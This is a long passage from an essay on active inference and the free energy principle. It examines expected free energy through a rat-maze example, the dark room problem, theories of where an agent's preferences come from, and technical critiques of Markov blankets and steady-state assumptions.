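In Da Costa and colleagues' scheme, the agent takes the action with the highest probability summed over plans, which here is visiting the signal, at 0.54. If the signal points left, the rat updates its beliefs and scores the remaining choices again. Left now has a G of 1.02, and right has 2.34. The rat has nothing more to learn about the arms, so its choice depends only on the food.

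Before the rat visits the signal, though, the plan to visit it and then go left scores the same as the plan to visit it and then go right. Each plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so neither can express "go where the signal points". If the rat could score that rule, the rule's expected surprisal over both steps would be 3.10, compared with 3.35 for entering an arm at once, and the rat would visit the signal first even if information gain didn't count toward the score. In this maze, the information gain makes up for the fact that the plans can't depend on what the rat observes.

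The scoring can also count the same information twice, because it scores each step separately and adds the results. This flaw doesn't show up in the maze because the rules prevent the rat from spending both steps at the signal. If the rat could do so, that plan would score highest, at 2.77, even though the second look would tell it nothing new.

### Where the search comes in

Estimating the present state, as the thermostat does, involves no comparison of plans. To choose what to do, an agent has to generate several plans, predict what each would bring, and score and rank them, and it carries out at most one. This is internal search in the full sense, which the thermostat does not do. The rat never enters the left arm blind, but its decision depends on a predicted result of doing so.

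Searching through plans takes a lot of computation because the number of plans grows quickly with their length. With four possible actions, there are 256 plans of four steps and more than a million of ten. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent could stop evaluating a plan as soon as its score falls far behind the best one, and they cite work suggesting that people do something similar when they foresee a large loss. They concede that this pruning is not enough for long plans. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) points to tree searches, including one that branches on possible observations as well as actions and so avoids the rigidity in the rat example.

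All this applies only to a system that actually computes G. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish active inference as a principle, on which the most likely courses of action are those with the lowest G, from active inference as a hypothesis about what brains compute. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) uses G in line with the principle, to pick out paths "of least action", a phrase from physics. A thrown ball also follows a path of least action without comparing paths, so describing a system's behaviour as minimising G is not evidence that the system searches among possible actions.

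### Whether G follows from free energy

The usual argument for expected free energy (G) is by contradiction. An agent that minimises free energy must expect its plans to minimise free energy in the future. If it expected anything else, it would choose plans that made it a different kind of agent, which contradicts the assumption that it minimises free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, noticed that this argument needs a definition of future free energy and that G is not the obvious one. Variational free energy compares the model with the beliefs an agent holds after an observation. Averaging this comparison over predicted observations gives what they call the free energy of the future. G instead uses the beliefs held before the observation, and therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. They conclude that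 G includes a drive to explore "by construction".

The free energy of the future never falls below expected surprisal, just as variational free energy never falls below surprisal. But the expected free energy, G, lies below expected surprisal if the agent's beliefs are accurate, and seeking information widens the gap.

The choice matters in the maze. Under the free energy of the future, with exact beliefs, a step in an arm scores 1.676 and a step at the signal 2.079, so the rat goes straight into an arm. Millidge and colleagues describe this quantity as actively discouraging exploration, which seems a little strong here. An equal improvement in predicted accuracy cancels its penalty on information, leaving the expected surprisal, which has no term for information.

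They propose minimising the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This score keeps the information gain and, unlike G, becomes variational free energy again once the observation arrives. They suggest it as a near "plug-in replacement" for G, but it amounts to G without the ambiguity term. In the maze, it gives 0.983 for an arm and 1.386 for the signal. Because it does not penalise the arms for being unreliable, the rat skips the signal again, which is a worse choice than it makes with G.

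One defence comes from the physics of the free energy principle. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states that G is an upper bound on the surprisal of a system's future "autonomous" states (its internal states and those through which it acts). *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives risk plus ambiguity from the probability of paths through such states, under added constraints. This is compatible with the work of Millidge and colleagues, whose bound concerns preferred observations. They knew of the physical argument and thought it moved the problem to justifying another quantity, the Gibbs free energy, but they allowed that a deeper connection might exist in continuous time.

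In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), Bert de Vries and colleagues instead kept variational free energy as the objective and changed the model by adding what they call epistemic priors. With suitable priors, free energy equals the expected G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term. Nuijten (2026) develops this result under the same title and presents planning as the same inferential process that governs perception and learning.

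The result is mathematically correct, but it depends heavily on the choice of priors. A prior proportional to exp(−cost) adds that cost to the free energy, whatever the cost is. So the theorem shows that an agent can pursue G by minimising free energy, but it doesn't explain why an agent that minimises free energy should pursue G. The epistemic priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still computing, which is unusual for a prior.

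In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) make the additions explicit by rewriting the free energy of the enlarged model as ordinary free energy plus a set of entropy terms. They find that even this does not amount to planning, because the inference is too optimistic. An agent that infers the future on the assumption that it finds food may conclude that it went left and that the food was on the left, although it controls only its own movement. A further term, taken from a 2024 paper by Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, corrects this by penalising uncertainty about which action to take in each state. Planning with G requires both sets of corrections. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which extends the epistemic priors to learning a model's parameters, makes the same point.

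According to Nuijten and colleagues, only the choice of corrections is specific to active inference. This largely supports Millidge and colleagues. Planning by G is a form of variational inference, but its objective contains terms that someone chose for their effects.

The terms improved performance when Nuijten and colleagues compared methods on three grid worlds, over 1,000 episodes each. In Frozen Lake, where an agent can use a step to scan for holes in the ice, full planning with G succeeded in 95.9 per cent of episodes, against 54.5 per cent with the planning correction alone. In Wumpus World, which hides pits and a monster, the success rates were 40.7 and 5.5 per cent. In RockSample, an agent can check rocks of unknown quality before sampling them, or leave for a reward of 1. Only the agent using the full method ever checked a rock, and it earned 4.01 on average, while the others walked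 to the exit.

The comparison is limited because, as in the maze, these methods hold the agent's beliefs about the layout fixed during planning. The agent therefore cannot plan to use what a check will reveal, so checking looks worthless without a bonus for information. A planner that could anticipate its own learning might check the rocks just to earn more reward.

Their algorithm also works without listing plans. It passes messages forwards and backwards through a model of the future, typically for up to 150 rounds, and ends with a probability for each action at each step. It still weighs alternatives by their predicted consequences before the agent moves, so it seems fair to call it internal search, though less obviously so than ranking a list of plans.

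Champion and colleagues raise another difficulty. The literature has four formulations of G but no agreed definition from which they all follow. They examined two candidate definitions. One yields all four formulations, but nobody had justified it, and it allows only preferences that the agent's own likelihood could generate. It would exclude the rat's preferences, which favour food over an empty arm by 14 to 1, because even the rich arm gives food at odds of only 3 to 1. The other definition has a justification but yields only two of the formulations, and neither is goal value plus information gain.

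### Soft and hard preferences

An agent needs a preference distribution before it can use G. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much the form of that distribution matters. They compared hard preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one state, with soft preferences, which spread it over several states and give more to those nearer the goal. They also varied what they call goal shaping. A shaped agent has a different preference for each step, which together mark out a route, while an unshaped agent has the same preference, for the final goal, at every step.

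Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes to cross a grid of nine tiles from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their moves did. Each considered up to 256 plans of four moves, six of which succeed.

All the agents with hard preferences and shaping reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and shaping took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally. Without shaping, the success rate rose, dropped sharply at around episode 50 and recovered, after which at least 60 per cent of the agents reached the goal in most episodes. Unshaped agents with soft preferences reached the goal 15 per cent of the time, and those with hard preferences 14.2 per cent. These figures seem to be shares of all steps, which would make the maximum 20 per cent,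 because an episode has five steps and the goal is four moves away. With only ten agents of each kind, the difference between 15 and 14.2 per cent is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The agents that performed best therefore had the least to work out, because their preferences already contained the route. They also learned less about the grid. The agents without shaped preferences eventually found all six successful paths, which might help them if something blocked one.

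The unshaped agents also showed that risk can be a poor measure of whether a plan serves a goal. They sometimes scored failing plans above successful ones because they had rarely tried the failing ones. For example, a hard preference might give 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each other tile. A familiar, successful plan spends three steps on tiles that are certainly not the goal, at a risk of 4.61 each, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where a plan leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over the nine tiles, for a risk of 1.91 a step and a total of 7.6. Risk alone therefore favors the unfamiliar plan. Other terms partly offset this, and the agents mostly did well because they pooled the recommendations of all their plans instead of following the top one. Torresan and colleagues note that the effect also pushes agents to try neglected plans, so it works as an unintended form of curiosity.

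### The absent goal again

Expected free energy provides a good answer to Scheffler's objection about goals that do not exist. The cat at the empty mouse-hole prefers to see a mouse and predicts that it is more likely to see one by waiting than by leaving. The preference and the prediction are both present states of the cat, and neither requires a mouse to be in the hole. Unlike a set point, the cat's plan also represents a future and a way to reach it.

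The answer also fits Lloyd Morgan's ducklings, which gave up on the dry tin. In these terms, experience changed what they predicted from going to the tin, while their preference for water could stay the same. The score keeps prediction and preference separate by using Q(o|π) for what will probably happen and P(o) for what the agent prefers. Yon and colleagues had asked for roughly this separation. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) lists the preference distribution and the generative model as separate components of an agent. The notation tends to hide the distinction because, as Champion and colleagues complain, authors write P(o) both for what an agent prefers and for what its model makes probable.

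The problem of the absent goal is solved for any system that holds such a preference and uses it to compare predicted futures. An observer who knows a system only by its behaviour still has to establish that it does this. A rat that visits the signal may want the information, or it may just like looking at signals. Scrambling the signal would help to distinguish these explanations. The information gain would fall to zero and the score of that step would rise to 2.079, so a rat that wanted information should head straight for an arm.

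The rat's preference for food, 0.7, is an arbitrary number chosen for the example. Torresan and colleagues also had to specify their agents' preferences in advance, and they compare this task to designing a reward function.

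## Where preferred observations come from

The rat in the maze prefers food because its modeller gave food a probability of 0.7. Nobody assigns a real rat its preferences, so a theory of purpose has to explain why the rat has this goal rather than another, and what would count as failing at it. Writers on active inference give three answers, sometimes in the same paragraph: a system's preferences are the states it typically occupies, the modeller stipulates them, or they come from learning and evolution.

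Four cases help separate these answers. A patient with flu has a temperature of 39 degrees. A climber goes up dangerous mountains for pleasure. A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food for three weeks. A thermostat is set to 21 degrees, but its relay is stuck shut, so the heater never switches off and the room has stayed at 30 degrees all winter. Most people would say that the fever is part of the body's defence, that the climber and the prisoner are doing what they mean to do, and that the thermostat is broken.

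### Whatever the system usually does

Da Costa and colleagues write that high-probability states are by definition attracting states, so a system that keeps its surprisal low is also maximising the value of its state. This idea is appealing because an observer could find out what a system prefers by recording which states it occupies most often.

If a goal is whatever a system usually does, any malfunction counts as a success once it has lasted long enough. Suppose a thermostat is set to 21 degrees, but a stuck relay keeps the room near 30 all winter. If someone opens a window for a minute, the room cools and then returns to 30. On this view, 30 degrees is the goal and the thermostat has achieved it. When an electrician frees the relay and the room falls to 21, the system enters a very improbable state, so the repair counts as a failure.

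Whether the fever is surprising depends on the period over which we count. Suppose that over a year the patient's temperature is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 37 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading of 39 is then four standard deviations above the mean, and its surprisal is 8 nats higher than that of a reading of 37. Over the three days of the flu, 39 is the usual reading and 37 would be the surprising one. Neither count distinguishes a fever from heatstroke, because a record of temperatures doesn't show which temperature the body is correcting towards. A feverish body at 38 degrees may shiver until it reaches 39, while a body with heatstroke is already above the temperature it is correcting towards and can't cool itself.

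The prisoner example raises the same problem, because hunger is typical of the three weeks but not of the prisoner's whole life, in which eating is typical. A climber who attempts one famous peak, once, has a goal that is improbable however we decide what is typical.

A defender could take the frequencies from the species instead of the individual. This would make a chronic illness a failure again, because most members of the species don't have it. But most human sperm never reach an egg, and reaching one is still what sperm are for. Bruineberg describes a single probability distribution as covering both the states an animal typically frequents and those it has to frequent. These states largely coincide for a healthy animal in its usual surroundings. They differ when something goes wrong, which is when the distinction matters most for a theory of purpose.

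### Whatever the modeller writes down

Stipulating the agent's preferences gives the right answer in all four cases, but only because the modeller already knows the answers. Da Costa and colleagues note that any scheme for optimising an objective can be recast as minimising surprisal by specifying the optimal values as the agent's preferences. A modeller can therefore give the prisoner a preference for refusing food and the climber a preference for exposed ridges. A thermostat that counts as faulty when the modeller sets its preferred temperature to 21 degrees counts as working if the modeller chooses 30 instead.

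*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that the minimum of free energy for an agent without preferences is the point at which its beliefs best fit the world, while for an agent with preferences it also depends on what the agent values. The paper suggests that in some laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, it may make sense to model a person as having no preference about the direction. This is sensible modelling, but it relies on the modeller's knowledge of what people care about.

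A modeller who is building a machine can safely stipulate its preferred observations, because the number they write down becomes part of the machine. When a modeller assigns such a number to an animal, it is a hypothesis, and something about the animal has to make it true or false.

### The dark room problem

The best-known dispute about the source of preferences starts from an apparent absurdity. The argument goes:

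1. An agent acts only to make its observations less surprising over time.
2. In a dark, silent, empty room, observations hardly change, so they are easy to predict.
3. An agent that can reach such a room should therefore go there and stay.
4. People and most other animals do nothing of the kind.

Hunger does not easily explain why an agent that only minimises prediction error would leave a dark room. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote Klein's point that someone lying in the room could predict the course of their hunger perfectly well, up to and including their death. It is unclear why such an agent would care that it was starving.

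*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the argument as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, rejects the step from the second premise to the third. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations by themselves, but the free energy principle concerns H(s|m), the average surprisal of the sensations under the agent's model m. If the model predicts a rich and changing world, a dark room is surprising however little happens in it.

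Suppose a model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 equally among twenty kinds of lit scene. Each moment in the dark then has a surprisal of 4.6, and each lit scene has a surprisal of 3.0, so the agent should leave even though the scenes outside are more varied than the darkness.

But the result depends on how finely the model divides up the scenes. With two hundred kinds of scene instead of twenty, each has a surprisal of 5.3, so the dark room again has the lower surprisal. Expected free energy removes this difficulty. If the agent expects all two hundred scenes equally, its predictions nearly match its preferences, so the risk of going out is only 0.01, against 4.6 for staying. If each scene also reveals which hidden state the world is in, going out adds no ambiguity, and the agent goes out. If the scenes are only noise, the ambiguity is 5.3, and the agent stays.

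Seth, Millidge and colleagues make a similar argument without the numbers in *Curious Inferences* (2020). They argue that the agent accepts more prediction error now in order to predict better later. This accounts for exploration, but exploration is only part of what people do outside dark rooms. Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that people replay favourite songs from which they have little left to learn, and that a terminally ill patient may take a long-planned trip despite having no future in which to use the information. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain riding rollercoasters or reading poetry in detail. Similarly, curiosity might explain the climber's first ascent of a ridge better than the fortieth.

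Friston's reply defeats the argument as stated by moving the explanation into the model, m. What remains to be explained is why m assigns darkness a probability of 0.01. An animal whose model assigned it 0.99 would stay in the room, and Friston notes that such animals live in caves. He says that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist". He calls this tautology deliberate and compares it with the one he sees in natural selection.

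Thornton, the information theorist, objected by describing four imaginary robot cameras at a football ground. All four minimise surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot tries to sharpen the blob's outline and crashes into a barrier. Another treats blobs as the least surprising kind of image and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. None of them films the match, yet each is doing what it should according to its own model. The robots are malfunctioning only relative to the job they were built to do.

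Clark, the philosopher, replied that selection would weed out the useless robots, but that this assumes a job and a period over which to judge them, and he couldn't see what in the theory fixed either. Friston answered that the job is to minimise free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less", and that for each environment there is one optimal model. Clark then asked which of the many inhabitants of a wood is the optimal one. Friston suggested ranking them by average surprise, which would measure how well each keeps to its own usual states but wouldn't explain why an owl hunts mice and a squirrel stores nuts.

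### Priors chosen afterwards

Sun and Firestone think that the reply to the dark room problem could explain any behaviour, because the theorist can choose a prior that fits after seeing the behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger, then they dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Skinner held that people who talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them are rewarding themselves, which he called "self-reinforcement". Noam Chomsky, reviewing Skinner's book in 1959, objected that a notion applied this broadly explains nothing. Sun and Firestone worry that self-prediction is either false or trivially true.

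To explain why a thirsty person drinks instead of no longer expecting a drink, the theorist can propose a prediction that evidence can't revise, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". But people on a religious fast or a hunger strike seem to revise it. The theorist could add exceptions to the prediction, but people have to learn the rules of a fast, and with enough exceptions the prediction only describes what the person did.

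Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that the predictions need not be fixed, because their precision can vary. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than those about the body. Van de Cruys and colleagues also describe a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics, finds that she isn't, and lowers the expectation, so that something like a goal turns into something like a belief. They say the theory makes testable claims once we specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations.

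This seems a reasonable description of the prisoner, and it avoids the list of exceptions, but it's less clear that it explains the strike. "The political expectation has more precision than the expectation of food" could just be another way of saying that the prisoner cares more about the cause than about eating. The account would explain more if someone could measure the precisions before the prisoner refused the first meal, or show from the prisoner's history why the precisions have those values.

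The reply also relies on "optimistic" predictions, which agents then act to fulfil. Sun and Firestone object that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. An optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation, while someone else predicts a feast with friends. The word therefore brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. Some defenders of the theory also reject the word. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* notes that an agent that sought out dark rooms would count as "optimistic" too.

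Pessimistic predictions pose a further problem. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If people act to fulfil their predictions, this person should drink too much rather than take precautions. Expected free energy can handle the example, because the agent can predict heavy drinking under one plan, prefer sobriety, and choose a different plan. But this works only if the preference is something other than a forecast, so the theory must still explain where the preference came from.

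### Purposes that the body does not set

The body is the most obvious source of preferred observations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to low blood sugar and to dehydration as examples of innate priors acquired by natural selection. The cybernetic reading of active inference, which has its roots in Ashby's essential variables, works best for these bodily preferences. It gives failure a clear meaning, because an animal whose blood sugar falls too far will die however it is modelled. It can also explain fever as a temporary change in one set point that helps to protect the others.

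Bruineberg argues that a purely cybernetic account, in which every action responds to or anticipates a departure from some homeostatic value, can't explain everything people do. It doesn't fit his example of an academic who skips dinner to finish a paper, or many social gestures. Whether someone takes an outstretched hand arguably has no bearing on their survival, yet refusing it can break a social norm or make a political statement.

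A cyberneticist could answer that the academic writes papers to earn a salary, which buys food. That might explain the academic, but it doesn't explain a prisoner who is willing to die. Sun and Firestone's "Homeostatic Room" also suggests that bodily needs don't account for every preference. They equip the dark room with a drip and a thermostat that keep every bodily variable where it should be, and they doubt that anyone would stay. The climber certainly wouldn't stay, even with those needs met.

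Bruineberg wants an account of such purposes that doesn't use goals as "unexplained explainers". He anticipates the objection that his appeal to social practices only moves the problem, because a practice already has a purpose. He answers that this divides the problem into the purpose of the practice and the individual's ability to take part in it. The division is useful, but it postpones the question of why the practice has that purpose.

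### Learning and selection

Learning can't be the whole answer if it means learning what usually happens, because the stuck thermostat would then come to prefer 30 degrees. Bruineberg recognizes that the priors have to come from an optimal world, not the actual one. He quotes Friston's suggestion that teachers, parents and other members of the species create such worlds for the learner. This probably describes much of childhood, and it could explain how the prisoner acquired a cause. But the standard of success then comes from the teachers, which leaves open where they got it.

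Evolution can end this regress without a further teacher. According to the selected-effects theory, which many philosophers of biology hold, the purpose of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors to survive and so helps to explain why there are hearts. A heart that has stopped still has the purpose of pumping, and is failing at it. On this theory a purpose can be rarely achieved, so sperm are for fertilising eggs even though most never do. Fever is likewise for fighting infection, provided that selection favoured it for that effect. For the thermostat, the maker's reasons for choosing the design take the place of selection, so its purpose is, correctly, to hold the room at 21.

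Friston's appeal to evolution resembles the selected-effects theory but is weaker. In the 2012 dialogue, he mentions that some people equate fitness with negative free energy. If they are right, we can infer from a history of selection only that a creature's ancestors kept to their characteristic states. Under the selected-effects theory, we look for the effect of a trait that benefited those ancestors, which we need to know to say what a damaged trait is failing to do.

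Selection also has limits as a source of purposes. It never favoured hunger strikes as such, so the prisoner's goal must come from more general capacities, such as loyalty, shaped by a particular upbringing. If chance assembled an exact duplicate of the climber, the duplicate would have no evolutionary history and therefore, on this theory, no purposes, even as it reached for the next hold. Some philosophers accept this uncomfortable consequence.

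### Living things that change what they maintain

All the answers so far assume that there is a settled set of states for the organism to prefer. Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the way living things produce and maintain themselves, deny this. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer wrote *Laying down a forking path* (2022) in response to papers claiming that enactivism and the free energy principle were compatible, or even that the principle had absorbed enactivism. They object that the principle assumes a steady state, in which the probability of finding the system in each of its states stays the same over time. A living thing can change which variables matter to it, the constraints on its behaviour, and the laws that govern how those variables change. When a tadpole becomes a frog, for example, it stops relying on gills and starts to breathe air, so it has to maintain different conditions.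 Di Paolo and colleagues add that they are criticising the principle as it stood when they wrote, and that they have no proof that a later version couldn't meet the objection.

In her doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which she describes as keeping the network at 400 kilovolts. The centre forecasts demand and can call on a power station in Snowdonia before people make their morning coffee. It needs the electricity it helps to supply, but if the power fails, its transistors and copper wires stay intact and it can restart when the supply returns. A bacterium's membrane and enzymes break down unless its metabolism keeps rebuilding them. Nave argues that only a system that must keep rebuilding itself in this way has its own existence as its goal. The control centre has a stable state that people find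 useful and call its goal.

Her book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), continues the criticism. As she understands the free energy principle, it treats survival as showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity over time. She objects that an organism's survival instead depends on replacing its material and on changes in what it can do that nobody could list in advance.

Defenders have possible replies. Friston had already said in 2012 that an organism's model must include wandering among many states, and that evolution and development change the model itself. A frog's model might therefore cover the tadpole too. *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* goes further and treats the goal as the continuing process by which an organism maintains its boundary, rather than a final state to reach.

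Neither reply is quite enough. If the model covers every stage in advance, someone must be able to list the stages, and Nave denies that anyone can. If the model may change whenever that lowers free energy, the stuck thermostat could succeed by coming to expect 30 degrees. Treating the process as the goal avoids both problems, but it gives up the idea that a fixed list of preferred observations defines what the organism is for, which concedes much of what the enactivists wanted.

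Nave's criterion handles the thermostat better than any distribution of typical states does. The thermostat has no goal of its own, so only its owner's purpose is going unmet. But in the prisoner's case, Nave's view has the same limit that Bruineberg found in cybernetics. A precarious metabolism may explain why the prisoner, unlike the thermostat, can have purposes at all, but it doesn't explain why this prisoner has a purpose that may be fatal.

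## The argument from persistence to inference

The free energy principle is the broader claim that anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising free energy. The thing's preferences are supposed to follow from its persistence, so if the principle is right, nobody has to assign preferred observations to a rat or a bacterium. Biologists often ask what things must do to exist. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* reverses the question, asking, "if things exist, what must they do?"

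Versions of the argument differ, and *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) attributes some of the confusion about it to dense expositions. In outline, it goes:

1. A thing that persists belongs to a random dynamical system, one that changes partly in a regular way and partly by chance, and this system has a steady state.
2. A Markov blanket separates the thing from its surroundings. This is a set of states that makes the inside statistically independent of the outside once we know the set.
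3. Each state of the blanket goes with an average internal state and with a probability distribution over external states. The average internal state therefore encodes a belief about what is outside.
4. The thing's internal and active states move, on average, in the direction that lowers the free energy of that belief.
5. We can therefore read the thing as inferring what is outside it and acting to keep its observations unsurprising.

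*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis, recounts how its author realised while working with Friston that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. Critics have since attacked most of the steps in the argument, and Friston and his collaborators have revised several.

### The steady state

The argument starts from the Langevin equation, which physicists use for things that chance disturbances keep jostling, such as a pollen grain in water:

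dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

Here x stands for all the states of the thing and its surroundings. The flow, f(x), is how fast x would change without the random fluctuation, ω. Once the system settles, x keeps changing but its probability distribution, the steady-state density p(x), does not.

At a steady state, we can rewrite the flow in terms of the surprisal, −ln p(x). In the simplest version,

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇[−ln p(x)],

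where ∇ gives the slope. The part with Γ, the strength of the fluctuations, pushes the system down the slope towards more probable states. The part with Q, the solenoidal flow, carries it round among equally probable states, like a walker circling a hill without gaining height.

Suppose a room's temperature drifts back towards 21 degrees, losing a tenth of the remaining gap each minute, while draughts add random fluctuations of amplitude Γ = 0.025. Its steady-state density is then a normal distribution around 21 with a standard deviation of half a degree. At 22 degrees, the surprisal rises by 4 nats per degree. Multiplying this by Γ gives a push of 0.1 degrees a minute back towards 21, which is the original drift. The drift keeps the room near 21, and this is why temperatures near 21 have low surprisal. Rewriting the drift as a descent on surprisal adds no fact about the room, and *The free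 energy principle made simpler but not too simple* itself calls the principle "(almost) tautological".

The rewriting still depends on assumptions. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that its standard derivation requires Gaussian noise with no memory, and that Q and Γ are only approximately constant in most nonlinear systems. The 2022 formulation lets Q vary and adds a correction term.

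The steady state is harder to defend as a condition of existing. A burning candle persists for hours as a distinct thing, yet its length never returns to an earlier value. The defence in the 2022 formulation is that existing over some timescale implies a probability density that stays the same over it. The candle meets this condition over a minute. But this defence is closer to a definition of existence than a finding about it, and it leaves out slower changes such as the tadpole's.

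### Two senses of "blanket"

The term "Markov blanket" comes from work on Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show how variables depend on one another. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A statistician who knows their values can ignore the rest of the network when predicting the variable. The blanket is a property of the statistician's model, and adding a variable may change the blanket.

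In the free energy principle, the blanket is supposed to be a thing's boundary. It consists of sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) illustrates this with a bacillus. Its interior supplies the internal states, its membrane the sensory states, and the filaments under the membrane the active states.

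Bruineberg and colleagues named the two uses in 2022, calling the statistical tool a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the supposed real boundary a Friston blanket. They objected that the mathematics of the first doesn't establish the second, so anyone who treats a blanket as the boundary of an agent needs a further philosophical argument.

The difference matters even within the mathematics, because a causal boundary need not be a statistical one. Suppose the cat at the mouse-hole saw the mouse go in two minutes ago. The outside world affects the cat only through its senses, which now register an empty hole. But its memory still carries information that its present sensations lack, about where the mouse is. So its inside is not independent of its outside given its present blanket states, because it has a memory, as we expect animals to.

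Biehl and colleagues proved this with a system of four quantities, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. The external and internal quantities don't directly influence each other. Each quantity by itself decays towards zero at a rate of 1, and every influence the scheme allows between quantities has a strength of −2/3. If the causal boundary were a Markov blanket, the external and internal quantities would be uncorrelated once we knew the sensory and active values. In the steady state that Biehl and colleagues calculated, the correlation given those values is about 0.15.

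Their second example shows the reverse. They set the allowed influences to −1/2 and added weak direct influences of about −0.08 across the boundary. The effects cancel, making the inside and outside exactly independent given the blanket, so the system has a perfect statistical blanket but no causal boundary.

In their reply, Friston and colleagues wrote that some of these observations were correct but that none of them "confound" the principle. They said it applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where the influences are missing as well as the correlations. They conceded that early formulations hadn't made this explicit, which made much of the critique understandable. The reply avoids the counterexamples by narrowing the principle to things that have both kinds of boundary, and somebody has to show that cells and animals are among them.

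### How narrow the class is

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested this on the simplest systems that could qualify. These are linear (each influence is proportional to its cause) and weakly coupled (the influences are small). If the influences are so small that their products can be ignored, the causal boundary is also a Markov blanket. When those products are included, it generally is not, because a sensory or active state that affects both sides leaves them correlated. Exact blankets then need special arrangements, such as influences that run in one direction around a loop, or parameters that happen to cancel.

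By itself this is not very damaging. With one quantity of each kind and every influence set to 0.1, the formula gives a leftover correlation of about 0.005, which most scientists would ignore. But an agent that barely interacts with its environment is an odd model of an animal, and the leftover correlation grows as the influences get stronger.

The condition on the solenoidal flow is a bigger problem. The argument connects the average flow with free energy only if there is no solenoidal coupling between the different kinds of state. Aguilera and colleagues found that, for weak coupling, this means removing the direct influence of sensory states on internal states and of active states on external states. This leaves a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states, in which neighbours influence each other equally strongly in both directions. An ordinary case of perception breaks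 this symmetry, since sunlight warms a lizard but the lizard has no comparable effect on the sun.

Biehl and colleagues had derived a similar chain from a version of the condition that allows solenoidal coupling between sensory and active states, and doubted whether the names "sensory" and "active" still suited its middle links. Friston and colleagues answered that such chains may be common where influences have a short range, as in a cell whose membrane covers its filaments. They also proposed another version of the condition that permits solenoidal coupling between internal and active states and between external and sensory ones. Aguilera and colleagues replied that they had found similar problems with this version and that it wasn't clear how it leads to free energy minimisation.

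Their results are for linear systems. They expect nonlinear ones to do worse, since more complicated interactions should make inside and outside harder to separate. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

### Whether internal states hold beliefs

Suppose a system does have a proper blanket. In the original 2013 version of the argument, the internal state itself encodes a probability distribution over external states, and this belief comes to match the correct distribution given the blanket's state.

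Biehl and colleagues refuted this with a simple system in which the active state influences the external state and there are no other influences. The system meets both blanket conditions. Given the active state, the best estimate of the external state is a quarter of the active state's value. But the internal state is cut off from everything, so it cannot encode this estimate or any other information about the outside.

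In another of their examples, the equations hold however wrong the belief is. The four quantities form a chain, and the best estimate of the external state is half the sensory state. Biehl and colleagues assigned the system a belief with a fixed centre. Because this belief doesn't depend on the active or internal states, it has no effect on the equations of motion. If its centre is 10 when the best estimate is 0, the divergence is 50 nats, but the system moves exactly as it would if the belief were correct.

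Later versions avoid both results by changing what encodes the belief. The most likely internal state given the blanket state, rather than the actual internal state, now encodes a distribution over external states. Biehl and colleagues agree that their technical critique doesn't apply to this version, but consider it a different proposal. The most likely internal state depends entirely on the blanket state, so it can't contain more information about external states than the blanket does. It is therefore unclear why we should attribute the belief to the internal state rather than the blanket.

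The later versions also require each sensory state to have a different most likely internal state, because otherwise one internal state would have to stand for two beliefs. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* therefore limits the straightforward application of the principle to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory states. Taken literally, this restriction excludes a thermostat with one sensor, one relay and one heater. Where each sensory state does have its own most likely internal state, the belief matches the world by definition, because the belief is defined as the correct distribution given the sensory state.

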